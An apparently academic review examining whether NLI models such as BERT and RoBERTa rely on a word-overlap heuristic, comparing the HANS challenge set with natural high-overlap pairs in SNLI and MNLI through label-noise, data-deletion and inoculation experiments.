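That would take only about 640 errors, or fewer than 4% of the true, copied sentences. For comparison, Williams and colleagues report that the majority label differs from the writer's label in 6.8% of the SNLI pairs that other workers checked. Those workers checked only about a tenth of SNLI, so most of the merged test relies on the writer's label alone. An error rate near 4% is unlikely because a copied sentence should be among the easiest to label, but the arithmetic alone can't rule it out.

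HANS provides some independent evidence, because its templates determine its labels. For the models to be exactly as accurate on SNLI's genuine counterexamples as on HANS, the share of wrong labels would have to be 55% based on BERT's scores and 64% based on RoBERTa's. If fewer than half of the labels are wrong, both models do worse on SNLI's genuine counterexamples than on HANS. Noise therefore makes the size of the failure on SNLI very uncertain, but only extreme noise would eliminate the failure.

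The models were trained on MNLI and tested on pairs from SNLI, and a change of dataset can also lower accuracy. Williams and colleagues found that ESIM, one of the older models later tested on HANS, scored 86.7% on SNLI after training on SNLI and 60.7% after training on MNLI. But every bin in the experiment comes from SNLI, including the one where RoBERTa scores 92.7%, so the change of dataset could explain a sudden fall at full overlap only if it lowered accuracy on those pairs in particular.

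### Attempts to check the labels

Nobody seems to have published a relabelling of SNLI's fully overlapping pairs, which would be the obvious way to settle the question. The closest work concerns NLI labels in general, and it gives reasons to worry about both datasets. *MERGE* (2025), which studies whether NLI models still succeed after small changes in wording, reports 30 SNLI and MNLI problems that every tested model got wrong. About two thirds of them had high label variation, meaning that annotators disagreed considerably. When models agree on an answer that differs from the official label, the label may be at least part of the problem.

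In *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference*, Jiang and de Marneffe (2022) examined 450 MNLI development pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed, and for which another group had collected 100 new labels per pair. They list high overlap as one of ten sources of disagreement and classify it under annotator behaviour. In their example, the premise is that something sounds convincing "in the mouths of the white townsfolk of Salisbury, N.C.", and the hypothesis is "White townsfolk in Salisbury, N.C. think it sounds convincing."

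Strictly, the hypothesis doesn't follow, because the premise only describes how something sounds when the townsfolk say it, and the townsfolk may not find it convincing themselves. Of the 100 new annotators, 68 still chose entailment, 27 neutral and 5 contradiction. Eight of the nine words in the hypothesis occur in the premise, so the pair would pass the 0.8 threshold. Its official label is entailment, so a model that relied on overlap would be marked correct.

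This suggests that labelling by majority can make a natural subset too easy. If overlap misleads most annotators, the pair counts as an entailment. The remaining non-entailed pairs contain differences that most annotators noticed, and these are probably easier for a model to detect too. HANS has no such filter. McCoy and colleagues found that linguists labelled 97% of a HANS sample correctly, but crowd workers only 76%. They also cite an experiment in which some people who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin.

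The effect may be small, since the crowd workers' mistakes on HANS didn't lean towards entailment. A few cases like the Salisbury pair also wouldn't change a subset's score by much.

*VariErr NLI* (2024) separates real mistakes from reasonable disagreement by having annotators explain each label they chose and, at least a month later, judge whether their own and each other's explanations made sense. In one pair, the premise describes people who made little effort to convert Asia's inhabitants to Christianity, even though Jesuits were present there. The hypothesis is "The Jesuit presence in Asia helped to convert local residents to Christianity", and ten of its twelve words occur in the premise. The annotators' second-round judgments supported the contradiction label and showed that an entailment label was an error. Researchers could apply the same procedure to the roughly 760 disputed SNLI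 pairs at modest cost.

### Clues in the wording of the hypothesis

Even when natural pairs are labeled correctly, their wording can reveal the label. A Stanford course handout lists the best-known patterns: entailed hypotheses use more general and approximate words, neutral ones are often longer and add modifiers, and contradictions contain more negation. A model can use all of these patterns to predict the label without using the premise.

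Models that see only the hypothesis do far better than chance on SNLI and MNLI, but not on HANS. *A Generative Approach for Mitigating Structural Biases in Natural Language Inference* reports that one such model scored only 48–50% on the three parts of HANS, where guessing would give 50%. The hypotheses in HANS contain no clues to the label. For example, "The artists saw the authors" could come from an entailed template or a non-entailed one.

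The same paper gives a rough idea of how much these clues help a full model. BERT's accuracy was 84.1% on the MNLI test set but 76.3% on the pairs in that set that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong. On SNLI, it fell from 90.5% to 80.6%. Part of each drop may have other causes, since pairs that fool one model are more likely to be difficult or wrongly labelled. If the clues help about as much in the high-overlap subset, they could explain 8 to 10 of the 37 points that separate RoBERTa-large's two scores on non-entailed pairs. We don't know how much they help there, because Joshi and colleagues didn't test a hypothesis-only model on their subset.

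The 0.8 threshold also affects which clues can occur. Joshi and colleagues note that crowd workers tend to negate the premise when they need a contradiction. The added "not" is one of the best-known clues in the data. It is usually a new word, so full overlap rules it out unless the premise also contains "not", while the 0.8 threshold allows it only in hypotheses of at least six words.

### Negation in the premise

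Even when every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, the premise can contain a negation that the hypothesis lacks. McCoy and colleagues found this pattern of negation in 133 of the 261 MNLI training pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic. In one of them, the premise is "I don't care" and the hypothesis is "I care." A model could label all 133 correctly by learning a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever only the premise is negated, and could keep using the overlap heuristic for everything else.

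An earlier experiment suggests that models do learn this second shortcut. In *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, McCoy and Linzen (2018) built sentence pairs around the verbs "heard", "believed", "felt" and "claimed". For example, they paired "They heard the miners were prepared to fight" with "They heard the miners." They kept 88 pairs after crowd workers checked them. Five recurrent networks, an older type of model than BERT, labelled between 3% and 24% of these pairs correctly.

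McCoy and Linzen noticed that most of the correct answers came from premises with an irrelevant negation, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance", where "no" has no bearing on whether they heard the tapes. When McCoy and Linzen removed the negation words from all the pairs, the best network fell from 24% (about 21 correct answers) to 3% (about 3), and two others fell from 17% to 3% and from 8% to 1%.

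The networks are old and the test is small, so we can't infer from these results how far RoBERTa-large relies on negation. But they do show that a correct answer on a high-overlap pair may have nothing to do with resisting the overlap heuristic. A similar deletion test on the natural subset would be harder to interpret, because removing the negation in "I don't care" would change the correct label to entailment.

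### Choosing natural pairs by whether overlap misleads

Researchers can also select natural pairs on which overlap misleads a model, whatever the amount of overlap. *A Generative Approach* used a model that was given only the words shared by the premise and the hypothesis. This model labelled 56.3% of the MNLI development pairs correctly, so the shared words alone carry a good deal of information about the label. The pairs it got wrong form the hard subset. BART, another pre-trained model, scored 86.4% on all the development pairs and 79.7% on the hard ones.

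The seven-point fall is larger than RoBERTa-large's 3.5-point gap on the natural subset, though the two figures compare different things, and it's much smaller than the collapse on HANS. But many of the hard pairs may contain new words, which were available to BART when it labelled the pairs. The result therefore shows that BART doesn't depend on the shared words alone, but not how BART would perform without new words.

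Filtering the data reduces these clues but may not remove them. *SEA-NLI* filtered its dataset partly to even out the overlap between labels. A baseline that uses only overlap still scored 54% on the normal version after filtering, about three points lower than before. On a separate hard version, it scored 40%, which is closer to guessing.

### How a model could pass one test and fail the other

A model could handle word meanings perfectly but ignore sentence structure. If the hypothesis contained a word missing from the premise, such a model would check whether that word fits the premise. Otherwise it would predict "entailment", unless only the premise was negated. It would get every non-entailed pair wrong in the HANS examples that McCoy and colleagues print, because none of those pairs has a new word in the hypothesis or a plain negation such as "not".

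Its score on the natural subset depends on how many of the non-entailed pairs have full overlap. Joshi and colleagues don't give that number, but Rajaee and colleagues counted such pairs in about 66,000 MNLI training examples that a simple model had failed to learn or had learned and then forgotten. Of 6,350 non-entailed pairs with an overlap of at least 0.8, 782 had full overlap, or about one in eight. (These 782 outnumber the 261 that McCoy and colleagues found in the whole training set, so the two groups must have matched words differently.)

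If one in eight pairs in the natural subset also overlap fully, the imaginary model would label the other seven eighths correctly, along with the half of the fully overlapping pairs in which only the premise is negated. It would score about 94%, almost the same as RoBERTa-large's 93.6%. If it got only 92.7% of the pairs with new words right, as RoBERTa-base did on SNLI, it would score about 88%. The true proportion of full overlap may well be lower than one in eight, because these examples were hard for a simple model, and the imaginary model would then score higher.

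RoBERTa-large is not this model, since it labels 56.2% of the non-entailed HANS pairs correctly. But it could score 93.6% on the natural subset while failing every fully overlapping pair there, if those pairs made up no more than 6.4% of the non-entailed ones. To find out whether it does, Joshi and colleagues would have to report its accuracy on the fully overlapping pairs separately, leaving out those where a negation gives the answer away.

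## Are the constructions in the built test rare in the training data?

According to Joshi and colleagues, HANS contains constructions that are rare in MNLI, which could explain why RoBERTa-large scores so much lower on it than on the natural subset. But "rare" can mean three things here, and a low score means something different in each case.

The grammar itself may be rare. "The senators paid in the office danced" contains a reduced relative clause (a relative clause without its "who were"), and a model may have seen too few of these to learn what they mean. It's also possible that the grammar is common but the pairing is rare. "The senators mentioned the artist" is a simple sentence, but few people would think of pairing it with "The artist mentioned the senators". Or only the label may be rare, because high-overlap pairs of any kind are seldom labeled non-entailment.

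Every non-entailed pair in HANS is rare in the last sense, and McCoy and colleagues attribute the overlap heuristic to this rarity. Rarity would offer a different explanation only if the grammatical constructions themselves were rare.

### How common is the grammar?

Nobody seems to have counted how often the fifteen non-entailed HANS constructions occur in MNLI. The closest count comes from *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task*, in which Nangia, Williams and colleagues (2017) tagged 1,000 MNLI development pairs for various features, mostly by hand. One sentence was active and the other passive in 3% of the pairs from genres that also appear in the training set, and in 2% of the pairs from the other genres.

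If the training set has the same 3%, it contains about 12,000 such pairs. This estimate is rough because it rests on only 15 pairs (3% of 500, assuming half the sample came from the training genres), so the true number could be anywhere from about 7,000 to 19,000. It also leaves out pairs in which both sentences are passive. Even so, MNLI's training set contains thousands of passives.

Other HANS constructions are even more common. About 5% of the tagged pairs contain a conditional, and 12–13% contain a verb such as "believe", "think" or "know", which HANS uses to test whether a reported claim is true. But Nangia and colleagues didn't tag reduced relative clauses or adverbs of probability, one of the two examples that Joshi and colleagues give, so there is no count to support the impression that these are rare.

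The competition results also show, on a small scale, the conflict between HANS and the natural subset. On pairs from the training genres that switch between active and passive, a simple recurrent network scored 75% and one of the best entries scored 88%, each above its overall accuracy. But BERT, a much stronger model, gets almost every non-entailed passive in HANS wrong. The scores on the natural pairs are imprecise because there are so few of them, but they don't suggest that the passive is difficult in itself.

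One of these natural pairs suggests why. Its premise is that three men "were flagged by capps", an airline screening system, and its hypothesis is "Capps never flagged anyone." A model can detect the contradiction from the word "never" without working out who flagged whom. It could train on thousands of pairs like this and learn very little about how a passive affects the roles in a sentence. This fits the conclusion of *Teaching Syntax by Adversarial Distraction* that existing NLI training sets don't naturally teach models that active and passive versions are equivalent, or how to tell a subject from a direct object.

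### How common are the pairings?

There is no published count of subject-object swaps in MNLI either, but figures from McCoy and colleagues set an upper limit. A non-entailed swap has full overlap, so it must be among the 261 training pairs that they found contradict the overlap heuristic. In 133 of those pairs, only the premise is negated, which leaves 128 that could be swaps. If all of them were, they would make up about one in 3,000 training pairs.

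The true number is probably much lower. One of the few examples that McCoy and colleagues print comes close to a swap, with the premise "A subcategory of accuracy is consistency" and the hypothesis "Accuracy is a subcategory of consistency." But neither sentence describes one person acting on another, so such examples would prepare a model poorly for the test's sentences about senators and artists.

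*Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) reports how many MNLI hypotheses could have their subject and object swapped to make new examples. Each hypothesis needed a full noun phrase as subject, another as object, and a verb other than "be" or "have". Leaving out the telephone transcripts, the entailed pairs yielded at most 1,215 examples, or roughly one for every 85 such pairs. The search ignored sentences with personal pronouns, such as "She met him", which have the same grammar. So the figure shows only that few hypotheses look like the ones in HANS, not that plain transitive sentences are rare in MNLI.

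In ten of the fifteen non-entailed HANS templates, the hypothesis is a piece of the premise. Such pairs are unusual in MNLI. Williams and colleagues found that only 0.9% of its hypotheses could be made by deleting words from the premise, compared with 2.5% in SNLI.

### How common are counterexamples?

The best counts are of labels rather than constructions. McCoy and colleagues count 2,158 fully overlapping pairs in the MNLI training set that support the heuristic and 261 that contradict it, so the heuristic is right for about 89% of them. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) counts 727 contradicting pairs in the same dataset. Rajaee and colleagues found 782 in a sixth of it.

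All three papers describe these as non-entailed pairs in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis, but none explains exactly how it matched words, which could matter a lot. The telephone transcripts, about a fifth of the training set, have little punctuation and few capitals, while the hypotheses written for them usually start with a capital. A program that treats "The" and "the" as different words, or a full stop as a word, would miss many pairs from the transcripts.

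There is some evidence that McCoy and colleagues used a strict rule. A hypothesis made by deleting words from its premise always has full overlap. If the 0.9% reported by Williams and colleagues holds for the training set, about 3,500 pairs have hypotheses made this way, which is more than the 2,419 fully overlapping pairs of both labels that McCoy and colleagues found. Whichever rule is right, counterexamples with full overlap are very rare, since even 727 would be less than 0.2% of the training set.

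McCoy and colleagues also break their counts down by heuristic. Their categories are nested, but subtraction gives separate groups that match the three parts of HANS. The last column gives BERT's percent accuracy on the non-entailed pairs in each part, which Min and colleagues averaged over 100 training runs.

| Hypothesis | Supporting pairs in MNLI | Contradicting pairs in MNLI | BERT on HANS, non-entailed |
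|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the premise, but not in one unbroken run | 884 | 189 | 28 |
| An unbroken run, but not a complete phrase or clause | 270 | 14 | 5 |
| A complete phrase or clause | 1,004 | 58 | 13 |

Across the three groups, BERT does better where counterexamples are more common. We would expect this if the number of counterexamples mattered, but the evidence is weak because, with only three groups, the order would match by chance one time in six.

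This kind of rarity might also help explain why RoBERTa-large does well on the natural subset. If only about one in eight of the subset's non-entailed pairs overlap fully, as in the part of MNLI that Rajaee and colleagues examined, then most of those pairs are the more common kind of counterexample, with only partial overlap. The two tests could therefore disagree even if every construction in HANS were familiar to the model.

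### BERT's accuracy on each construction

If rare grammar were the main cause, models should fail on the unusual constructions and do better on the plain ones. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent on all fifteen non-entailed templates, first in the single run that McCoy and colleagues reported in 2019 and then averaged over the 100 runs that Min and colleagues used.

| Construction | Premise | Hypothesis | One run | 100 runs |
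|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | 0 | 19 |
| Passive | The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | 0 | 1 |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. | The presidents saw the tourists. | 39 | 45 |
| Prepositional phrase | The judge behind the manager saw the doctors. | The doctors saw the manager. | 25 | 41 |
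| Relative clause | The actors called the banker who the tourists saw. | The banker called the tourists. | 18 | 33 |
| Clause as object | The managers heard the secretary resigned. | The managers heard the secretary. | 2 | 2 |
| Prepositional phrase on subject | The managers near the scientist shouted. | The scientist shouted. | 6 | 12 |
| Relative clause on subject | The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor. | The senator saw the actor. | 1 | 7 |
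| Reduced relative clause | The senators paid in the office danced. | The senators paid in the office. | 0 | 0 |
| Verb without its object | Before the actors presented the doctors arrived. | The actors presented the doctors. | 10 | 6 |
| Inside an "unless" clause | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. | The senators ran. | 50 | 41 |
| Outside an "unless" clause | Unless the authors saw the students, the doctors resigned. | The doctors resigned. | 0 | 0 |
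| Reported claim | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. | The lawyer saw the banker. | 22 | 17 |
| "Or" | The judges resigned, or the athletes saw the author. | The athletes saw the author. | 1 | 1 |
| Adverb | Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | 8 | 6 |

The swaps are the clearest problem for the idea that rare grammar causes the failures, because their grammar is not unusual. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) reports that accuracy on swaps ranged from 0% to 66.2% over 100 runs, so BERT's zero in the 2019 run was partly bad luck. But the average of 19% is lower than the scores for conjunctions, prepositional phrases and relative clauses in the same part of HANS, whose premises are all more complicated.

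BERT's scores on the passives are hard to explain by rare grammar alone, although the passives at first look like a better case for it. BERT scored 0% on the non-entailed passives but 100% on the entailed ones, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" with "The tourists supported the authors." If BERT had never learned the passive and read it as an active sentence, it would take this premise to mean that the authors supported the tourists. A model that kept track of roles would then reject the hypothesis, but BERT accepted every such pair. Misreading the passive therefore explains both scores only if BERT also ignores who did what to whom, as it mostly does with the swaps.

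If BERT failed only because the passive was unfamiliar, we might also expect it to make mistakes in both directions. Unfamiliar grammar could explain why BERT can't determine the right answer, but not why it always answers "entailment". Explaining that requires something like the overlap heuristic as a fallback.

For the adverbs, however, the explanation that Joshi and colleagues offer works without the heuristic. BERT scored 8% on the non-entailed adverbs and 100% on the entailed ones, such as "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager". A model that ignored the adverbs would show this pattern, but the scores fit the heuristic equally well.

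Conjunctions show that a construction can be common and still be hard for BERT. "And" is one of the most common words in English, but BERT got only 39% of the non-entailed conjunctions right, answering "entailment" for the other 61%. It answered "entailment" for 77% of the entailed ones, its lowest score on any entailed template. BERT seems to have used the structure of these sentences a little, but not enough to label them reliably.

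Two other results separate the effect of the construction from the effect of the inference being tested. The two "unless" templates use the same kind of premise, so the rarity of "unless" can't explain why BERT averaged 41% when the hypothesis repeated the clause after "unless" and 0% when it repeated the other clause. BERT also scored 2% on pairs with premises like "The managers heard the secretary resigned", although McCoy and colleagues had chosen verbs that appear in MNLI in each pattern.

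Rare pairings fit these results better, because a pairing can be rare even when its grammar is common. Someone asked to write a false sentence about "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists" is unlikely to write "The presidents saw the tourists." But all fifteen pairings are probably rare, so without a count for each we can't tell whether rarity explains why BERT scores 45% on one and 0% on another.

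Min and colleagues describe two ways a model could fail on these pairs. It may not have learned the necessary grammar in pre-training, or it may have learned the grammar but not use it, because few MNLI pairs show that grammar affects the label. They call the second possibility the Missed Connection Hypothesis. Their experiments with extra training support it for most constructions but not for passives, where the model may lack the grammatical knowledge. If so, Joshi and colleagues could be right about passives but not about swaps.

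### Deleting counterexamples from the training data

Comparing constructions is an indirect test, since they differ in many ways besides rarity. Tu and colleagues changed the training data instead. They deleted increasing shares of the non-entailed MNLI pairs, starting with those that had the most overlap, then trained several models on the remaining data and tested them on HANS. For comparison, they deleted the same number of training pairs at random.

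With the full training data, BERT-base averaged 62.5% on all of HANS and RoBERTa-large averaged 77.1%. A model that always answers "entailment" would get 50%. Accuracy fell as Tu and colleagues deleted more counterexamples. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pre-trained models were close to 50%, no better than models without pre-training, though RoBERTa-large remained slightly more accurate than the others. Deleting pairs at random left accuracy about the same.

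This is the best evidence that the rarity of counterexamples matters. The models stopped getting HANS right after the deletion, which removed about 25,000 pairs, roughly a tenth of the non-entailed ones, and no entailed pairs. Unless passives, adverbs and the other constructions are concentrated in the deleted pairs, the models saw almost as many of them as before.

Only 727 of those 25,000 pairs had full overlap by Tu and colleagues' count. All the others contained at least one new word, so they weren't swaps or any other kind of pair found in HANS. Accuracy kept falling as these pairs were removed, so they too seem to have taught the models not to rely on overlap. If so, a model can benefit from counterexamples without seeing a particular HANS construction in them.

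The experiment is less informative about constructions that models fail on even with the full training data. BERT gets about 1% of the non-entailed passives right with that data, so deleting pairs can hardly lower its accuracy on them. The fall in accuracy must come from constructions that models had partly mastered. Models could still be failing on the others because those constructions are rare in the training data. Testing this directly would require deleting passives or adverbs from the training data while keeping the counterexamples.

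Tu and colleagues also found that BERT is slow to learn from counterexamples. During training, its accuracy on all MNLI development pairs stopped rising after about five epochs, but its accuracy on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap rose until about the tenth. Joshi and colleagues trained for only three epochs, so training may have ended before their models had learned all they could from the rare pairs. Longer training doesn't reliably fix this, though. When Rajaee and colleagues increased training from three epochs to twenty, accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs rose from 29.3% to 32.6% for BERT and stayed at 48.2% for RoBERTa.

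### Deleting them from a second stage only

Rajaee and colleagues also ran a deletion experiment and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They used a two-stage training method from *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues, 2021). The model first trains on all of MNLI, then trains for a few more epochs on only the "forgettable" examples, those that a much simpler model never learned or learned and later got wrong.

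The simple model averages the words of each sentence and ignores their order, so it does badly on pairs where shared words are misleading. About 63,000 MNLI pairs were forgettable for it. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that a second stage of training on these pairs raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 62.9% to 70.5%, while the same number of randomly chosen pairs raised it only to 63.6%.

An obvious explanation is that the forgettable examples include many counterexamples. To test this, Rajaee and colleagues removed the counterexamples from the second stage. The table gives percent accuracy on the non-entailed HANS pairs, averaged over three runs.

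| Second stage | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3 | 48.2 |
| All forgettable examples | 55.9 | 69.7 |
| Without 782 non-entailed pairs with full overlap | 50.3 | 66.1 |
| Without 6,350 non-entailed pairs with overlap of at least 0.8 | 51.1 | 60.8 |

BERT kept about four fifths of its improvement in both cases. RoBERTa kept about four fifths without the 782 pairs and three fifths without the 6,350. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that counterexamples are not the main reason the method works. That seems fair for BERT, but RoBERTa's loss of 8.9 points is about three times the spread between its runs, so the counterexamples contributed to its improvement.

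The two experiments are compatible because they withhold different amounts of training on the pairs. Tu and colleagues' models never saw the deleted pairs, whereas Rajaee and colleagues' models trained on all of theirs in the first stage and missed only a second round. The first stage also matters a good deal in this method, since Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues report that models trained only on forgettable examples perform poorly.

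Rajaee and colleagues also deleted fewer pairs, at most 6,350, which is about a quarter of the number Tu and colleagues had deleted when accuracy reached chance.

The examples that remained in the second stage could also have weakened the heuristic. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues measured overlap as the number of words two sentences share, divided by the number of distinct words in the pair. In MNLI as a whole, this averages 0.33 for entailed pairs and 0.22 for the others. Among the forgettable examples the order is reversed, with 0.26 for entailed pairs and 0.30 for the others. Deleting 782 of some 66,000 pairs would hardly change those averages, so higher overlap would still not predict entailment in the second-stage data.

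Rajaee and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that a model can improve on HANS without training on the most obvious counterexamples again. Showing that a model could improve without ever having seen them would require deleting the pairs from both stages.

A later experiment did remove hard examples from training altogether, though it didn't select them by overlap. In *Fighting Bias with Bias*, Reif and Schwartz (2023) used three automatic methods to find examples that go against the usual patterns in a dataset. One method picks out the NLI pairs that a model gets wrong when given only the hypothesis. For each method, they trained RoBERTa-large and DeBERTa-large without these examples, which left 79% of MNLI, and tested the models on examples of the same kind.

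Across four datasets, accuracy on those test examples was on average 10 to 32 points lower than with training on the full data, depending on the method. Models trained without the unusual examples also did worse on challenge sets such as HANS. The deleted fifth of MNLI must have included difficult pairs of many kinds, so we can't tell from this result how much of the harm came from losing high-overlap counterexamples. But it fits Tu and colleagues' conclusion that even large pre-trained models depend on exceptions in their training data.

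## Does a little extra training remove the failure?

If a model fails HANS because it has rarely seen such sentence pairs, a few extra examples should fix the problem. If it fails because it can't process the sentences, extra examples should do little. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, turned this reasoning into a procedure for finding out why a model fails a challenge set. They call it inoculation because the model receives a small dose of the material it fails on. (The word has since acquired a second meaning. In *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), it refers to training a model to give harmful answers only after a special marker, so that it won't give them when the marker is absent.)

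### The procedure and its three outcomes

The procedure starts with a model trained on an ordinary dataset such as MNLI. The researcher measures its accuracy on the ordinary test set and on the challenge set, and the difference is the gap. The researcher then trains the model further on a small number of challenge examples until accuracy on ordinary development data hasn't improved for five epochs, and measures accuracy again on the ordinary test set and on challenge examples the model hasn't trained on.

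Liu and colleagues distinguish three outcomes. The gap may close while ordinary accuracy stays high, which suggests that the model could learn the material but its original training data lacked variety. Both accuracies may stay the same, which points to a weakness of the model, since even training on challenge examples doesn't help. Or ordinary accuracy may drop, whatever happens on the challenge set, probably because the two datasets differ systematically, such as in how often each label occurs, and the model has adapted to one at the expense of the other.

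They tried the procedure on five "stress tests" from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (Naik, Ravichander and colleagues, 2018), each targeting a type of error NLI models often made.

| Stress test | How the pairs are made | Result of inoculation |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | "and true is true" added to an MNLI hypothesis | Gap closes |
| Negation | "and false is not true" added to an MNLI hypothesis | Gap closes |
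| Spelling errors | One word of an MNLI hypothesis misspelled | Little change |
| Length mismatch | "and true is true" added five times to an MNLI premise | Little change |
| Numerical reasoning | New pairs built from algebra problems | Gap closes, but MNLI accuracy falls |

The models were ESIM and DA, two of the four that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS. On the word overlap and negation tests, ESIM needed only 100 examples, less than 0.03% of the size of MNLI's training set, to close more than 90% of the gap. Spelling errors remained hard even for a version of ESIM that processes individual letters. The lack of change on length mismatch is less informative, because ESIM had done only about 2.5% worse on that test to begin with.

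On numerical reasoning, 100 examples closed ESIM's entire gap, but Liu and colleagues doubted that the model had learned any arithmetic. They found that three rules that don't use the numbers label 82% of the test correctly. If neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than", the answer is contradiction. If the hypothesis contains one of these phrases, the answer is neutral. Otherwise, it is entailment.

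The procedure also requires a reasonable mix of labels. The stress tests include a sixth test, on antonyms, in which every pair is a contradiction. A model could get every pair right by always answering "contradiction", but it would then do badly on MNLI.

A drop in ordinary accuracy can also depend on how the researcher combines the extra examples. In *Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2023) inoculated RoBERTa-large on a version of NLI in which the premise is a table of facts. After training on 500 examples with altered numbers, the model's accuracy rose from 67.2% to 85.4% on such examples but fell from 72.7% to 62.1% on the ordinary test set. When they trained it on a mixture of five challenge sets, with 500 examples from each, it scored 82.0% on the altered numbers and 72.6% on the ordinary test set. The drop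 therefore doesn't prove that a model must give up one kind of accuracy to gain the other.

### A "word overlap" test that lowers overlap

ESIM's quick recovery on the word overlap test doesn't show that it would recover as quickly on HANS, because the two tests are nearly opposites. Suppose a premise contains all six words of a hypothesis. Appending "and true is true" to the hypothesis adds four words that the premise probably lacks, so the overlap falls from 1 to 0.6. The label stays the same because the added statement is always true.

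Models also make different errors on the two tests. They wrongly answer "entailment" on HANS, but Naik and colleagues found that their errors on the word overlap test were mostly wrong answers of "neutral". For a simple recurrent network, these made up 38.5% of errors on ordinary MNLI pairs and 83.2% on the word overlap test. A model can correct them by learning to ignore one fixed phrase, but that wouldn't help it recognize that "The senators mentioned the artist" doesn't entail "The artist mentioned the senators".

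Naik and colleagues also showed that extra training can teach a network to ignore a particular phrase without teaching it to ignore irrelevant statements in general. They retrained the recurrent network on MNLI plus a copy of every training pair with "and false is not true" added. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to the 70.2% it scored on ordinary pairs. But when they replaced the phrase in the test with "green is not red", it scored only 49.0%.

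### Adding HANS examples to the training data

McCoy and colleagues similarly generated 30,000 new pairs from HANS's thirty templates and added them to the MNLI training set. This is much more extra data than inoculation uses, about 8% of the size of MNLI, and the models trained on it alongside MNLI rather than afterwards. BERT then scored 100% on every part of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy stayed at 84%.

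DA didn't recover in the same way. It ignores word order, so it can't distinguish a sentence from one with its subject and object swapped. Even with the extra training, it scored 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. It reached 100% on the non-entailed constituent pairs, where a word such as "probably" or "unless" is enough to suggest the answer. DA's result is a useful check on the reasoning behind inoculation, because we know in advance that the model has a weakness, and extra examples failed to remove it.

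BERT may have scored perfectly only because it had memorised the templates. To test this, McCoy and colleagues ran five more experiments, each time leaving six of the thirty templates out of the training data and testing BERT on those six. The table shows its accuracy in percent on the constructions that appear with both labels.

| Construction | Non-entailed, MNLI training only | Non-entailed, template withheld | Entailed, template withheld |
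|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrase | 25 | 97 | 100 |
| Relative clause | 18 | 84 | 100 |
| Adverb | 8 | 84 | 96 |
| Reported claim | 22 | 98 | 43 |
| Inside an "unless" or "because" clause | 50 | 100 | 3 |
| Outside an "unless" or "although" clause | 0 | 17 | 97 |
| Conjunction | 39 | 8 | 100 |
| Passive | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For conjunctions and passives, they withheld examples of each label in a separate experiment, so BERT still trained on examples with the other label. For the other constructions, they withheld examples of both labels together.

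Across the fifteen non-entailed templates, BERT averaged 12% after ordinary training. After the extra training, it averaged 56% on templates it hadn't trained on, so it had learned something more general than the templates. But its average on the entailed templates fell from 98% to 73%, which means that part of the improvement came from a greater tendency to answer "non-entailment".

BERT scored 100% on the "unless" clauses, where rejecting the second sentence is correct. But it also rejected 97% of pairs like "Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors" with "The banker ran", where the second sentence does follow from the first. It seems to have rejected anything taken from an opening clause, whichever word introduced the clause, so the 100% is not good evidence of perfect transfer.

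The adverb results count against Joshi and colleagues' suggestion that rare adverbs help explain RoBERTa-large's low score. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed adverb pairs rose from 8% to 84% without any training on the HANS adverb templates, and it still labeled 96% of the entailed pairs correctly, such as those with "Certainly the lawyers advised the manager." BERT must already have learned the difference between "certainly" and "probably" from pre-training or MNLI, but had not applied it to these pairs. Unfamiliar adverbs therefore don't explain BERT's failure, and they are even less likely to explain that of RoBERTa-large, which had much more pre-training.

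Joshi and colleagues' other example, passives, turned out differently. BERT rejected every entailed passive when the only passives in its training data were non-entailed, and it accepted every non-entailed passive when the only ones in training were entailed. In both experiments, it gave all passives the label it had seen on passives in training, regardless of who had helped whom.

BERT also improved on another research group's sentences. On the non-entailed pairs, its accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. It still labelled all the entailed pairs correctly, so the improvement wasn't just a shift towards answering "non-entailment".

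### A few hundred swapped sentences

Min and colleagues used far fewer examples and didn't take them from HANS. They took a hypothesis from MNLI, such as "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", and used it as a premise. They then swapped its subject and object to make the new hypothesis, "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labeled the pair neutral. Some of these labels were wrong, since "The buyer met the seller" suggests that the seller met the buyer, but the errors did no visible harm.

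They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs to MNLI and trained BERT 15 times with each number. Average accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS rose from 28% to 46%, 71% and 73% respectively, while accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. Most of the improvement came from about 400 examples, roughly 0.1% of the training set.

The kind of example mattered more than the number. When Min and colleagues kept the original MNLI premise and swapped only the hypothesis, 1,215 examples raised accuracy to just 44%. Pairs made by turning active sentences into passives brought it to 31%, and pairs with randomly shuffled words and random labels did not reliably improve it. BERT apparently learned most from pairs of plain sentences with the same words but different meanings.

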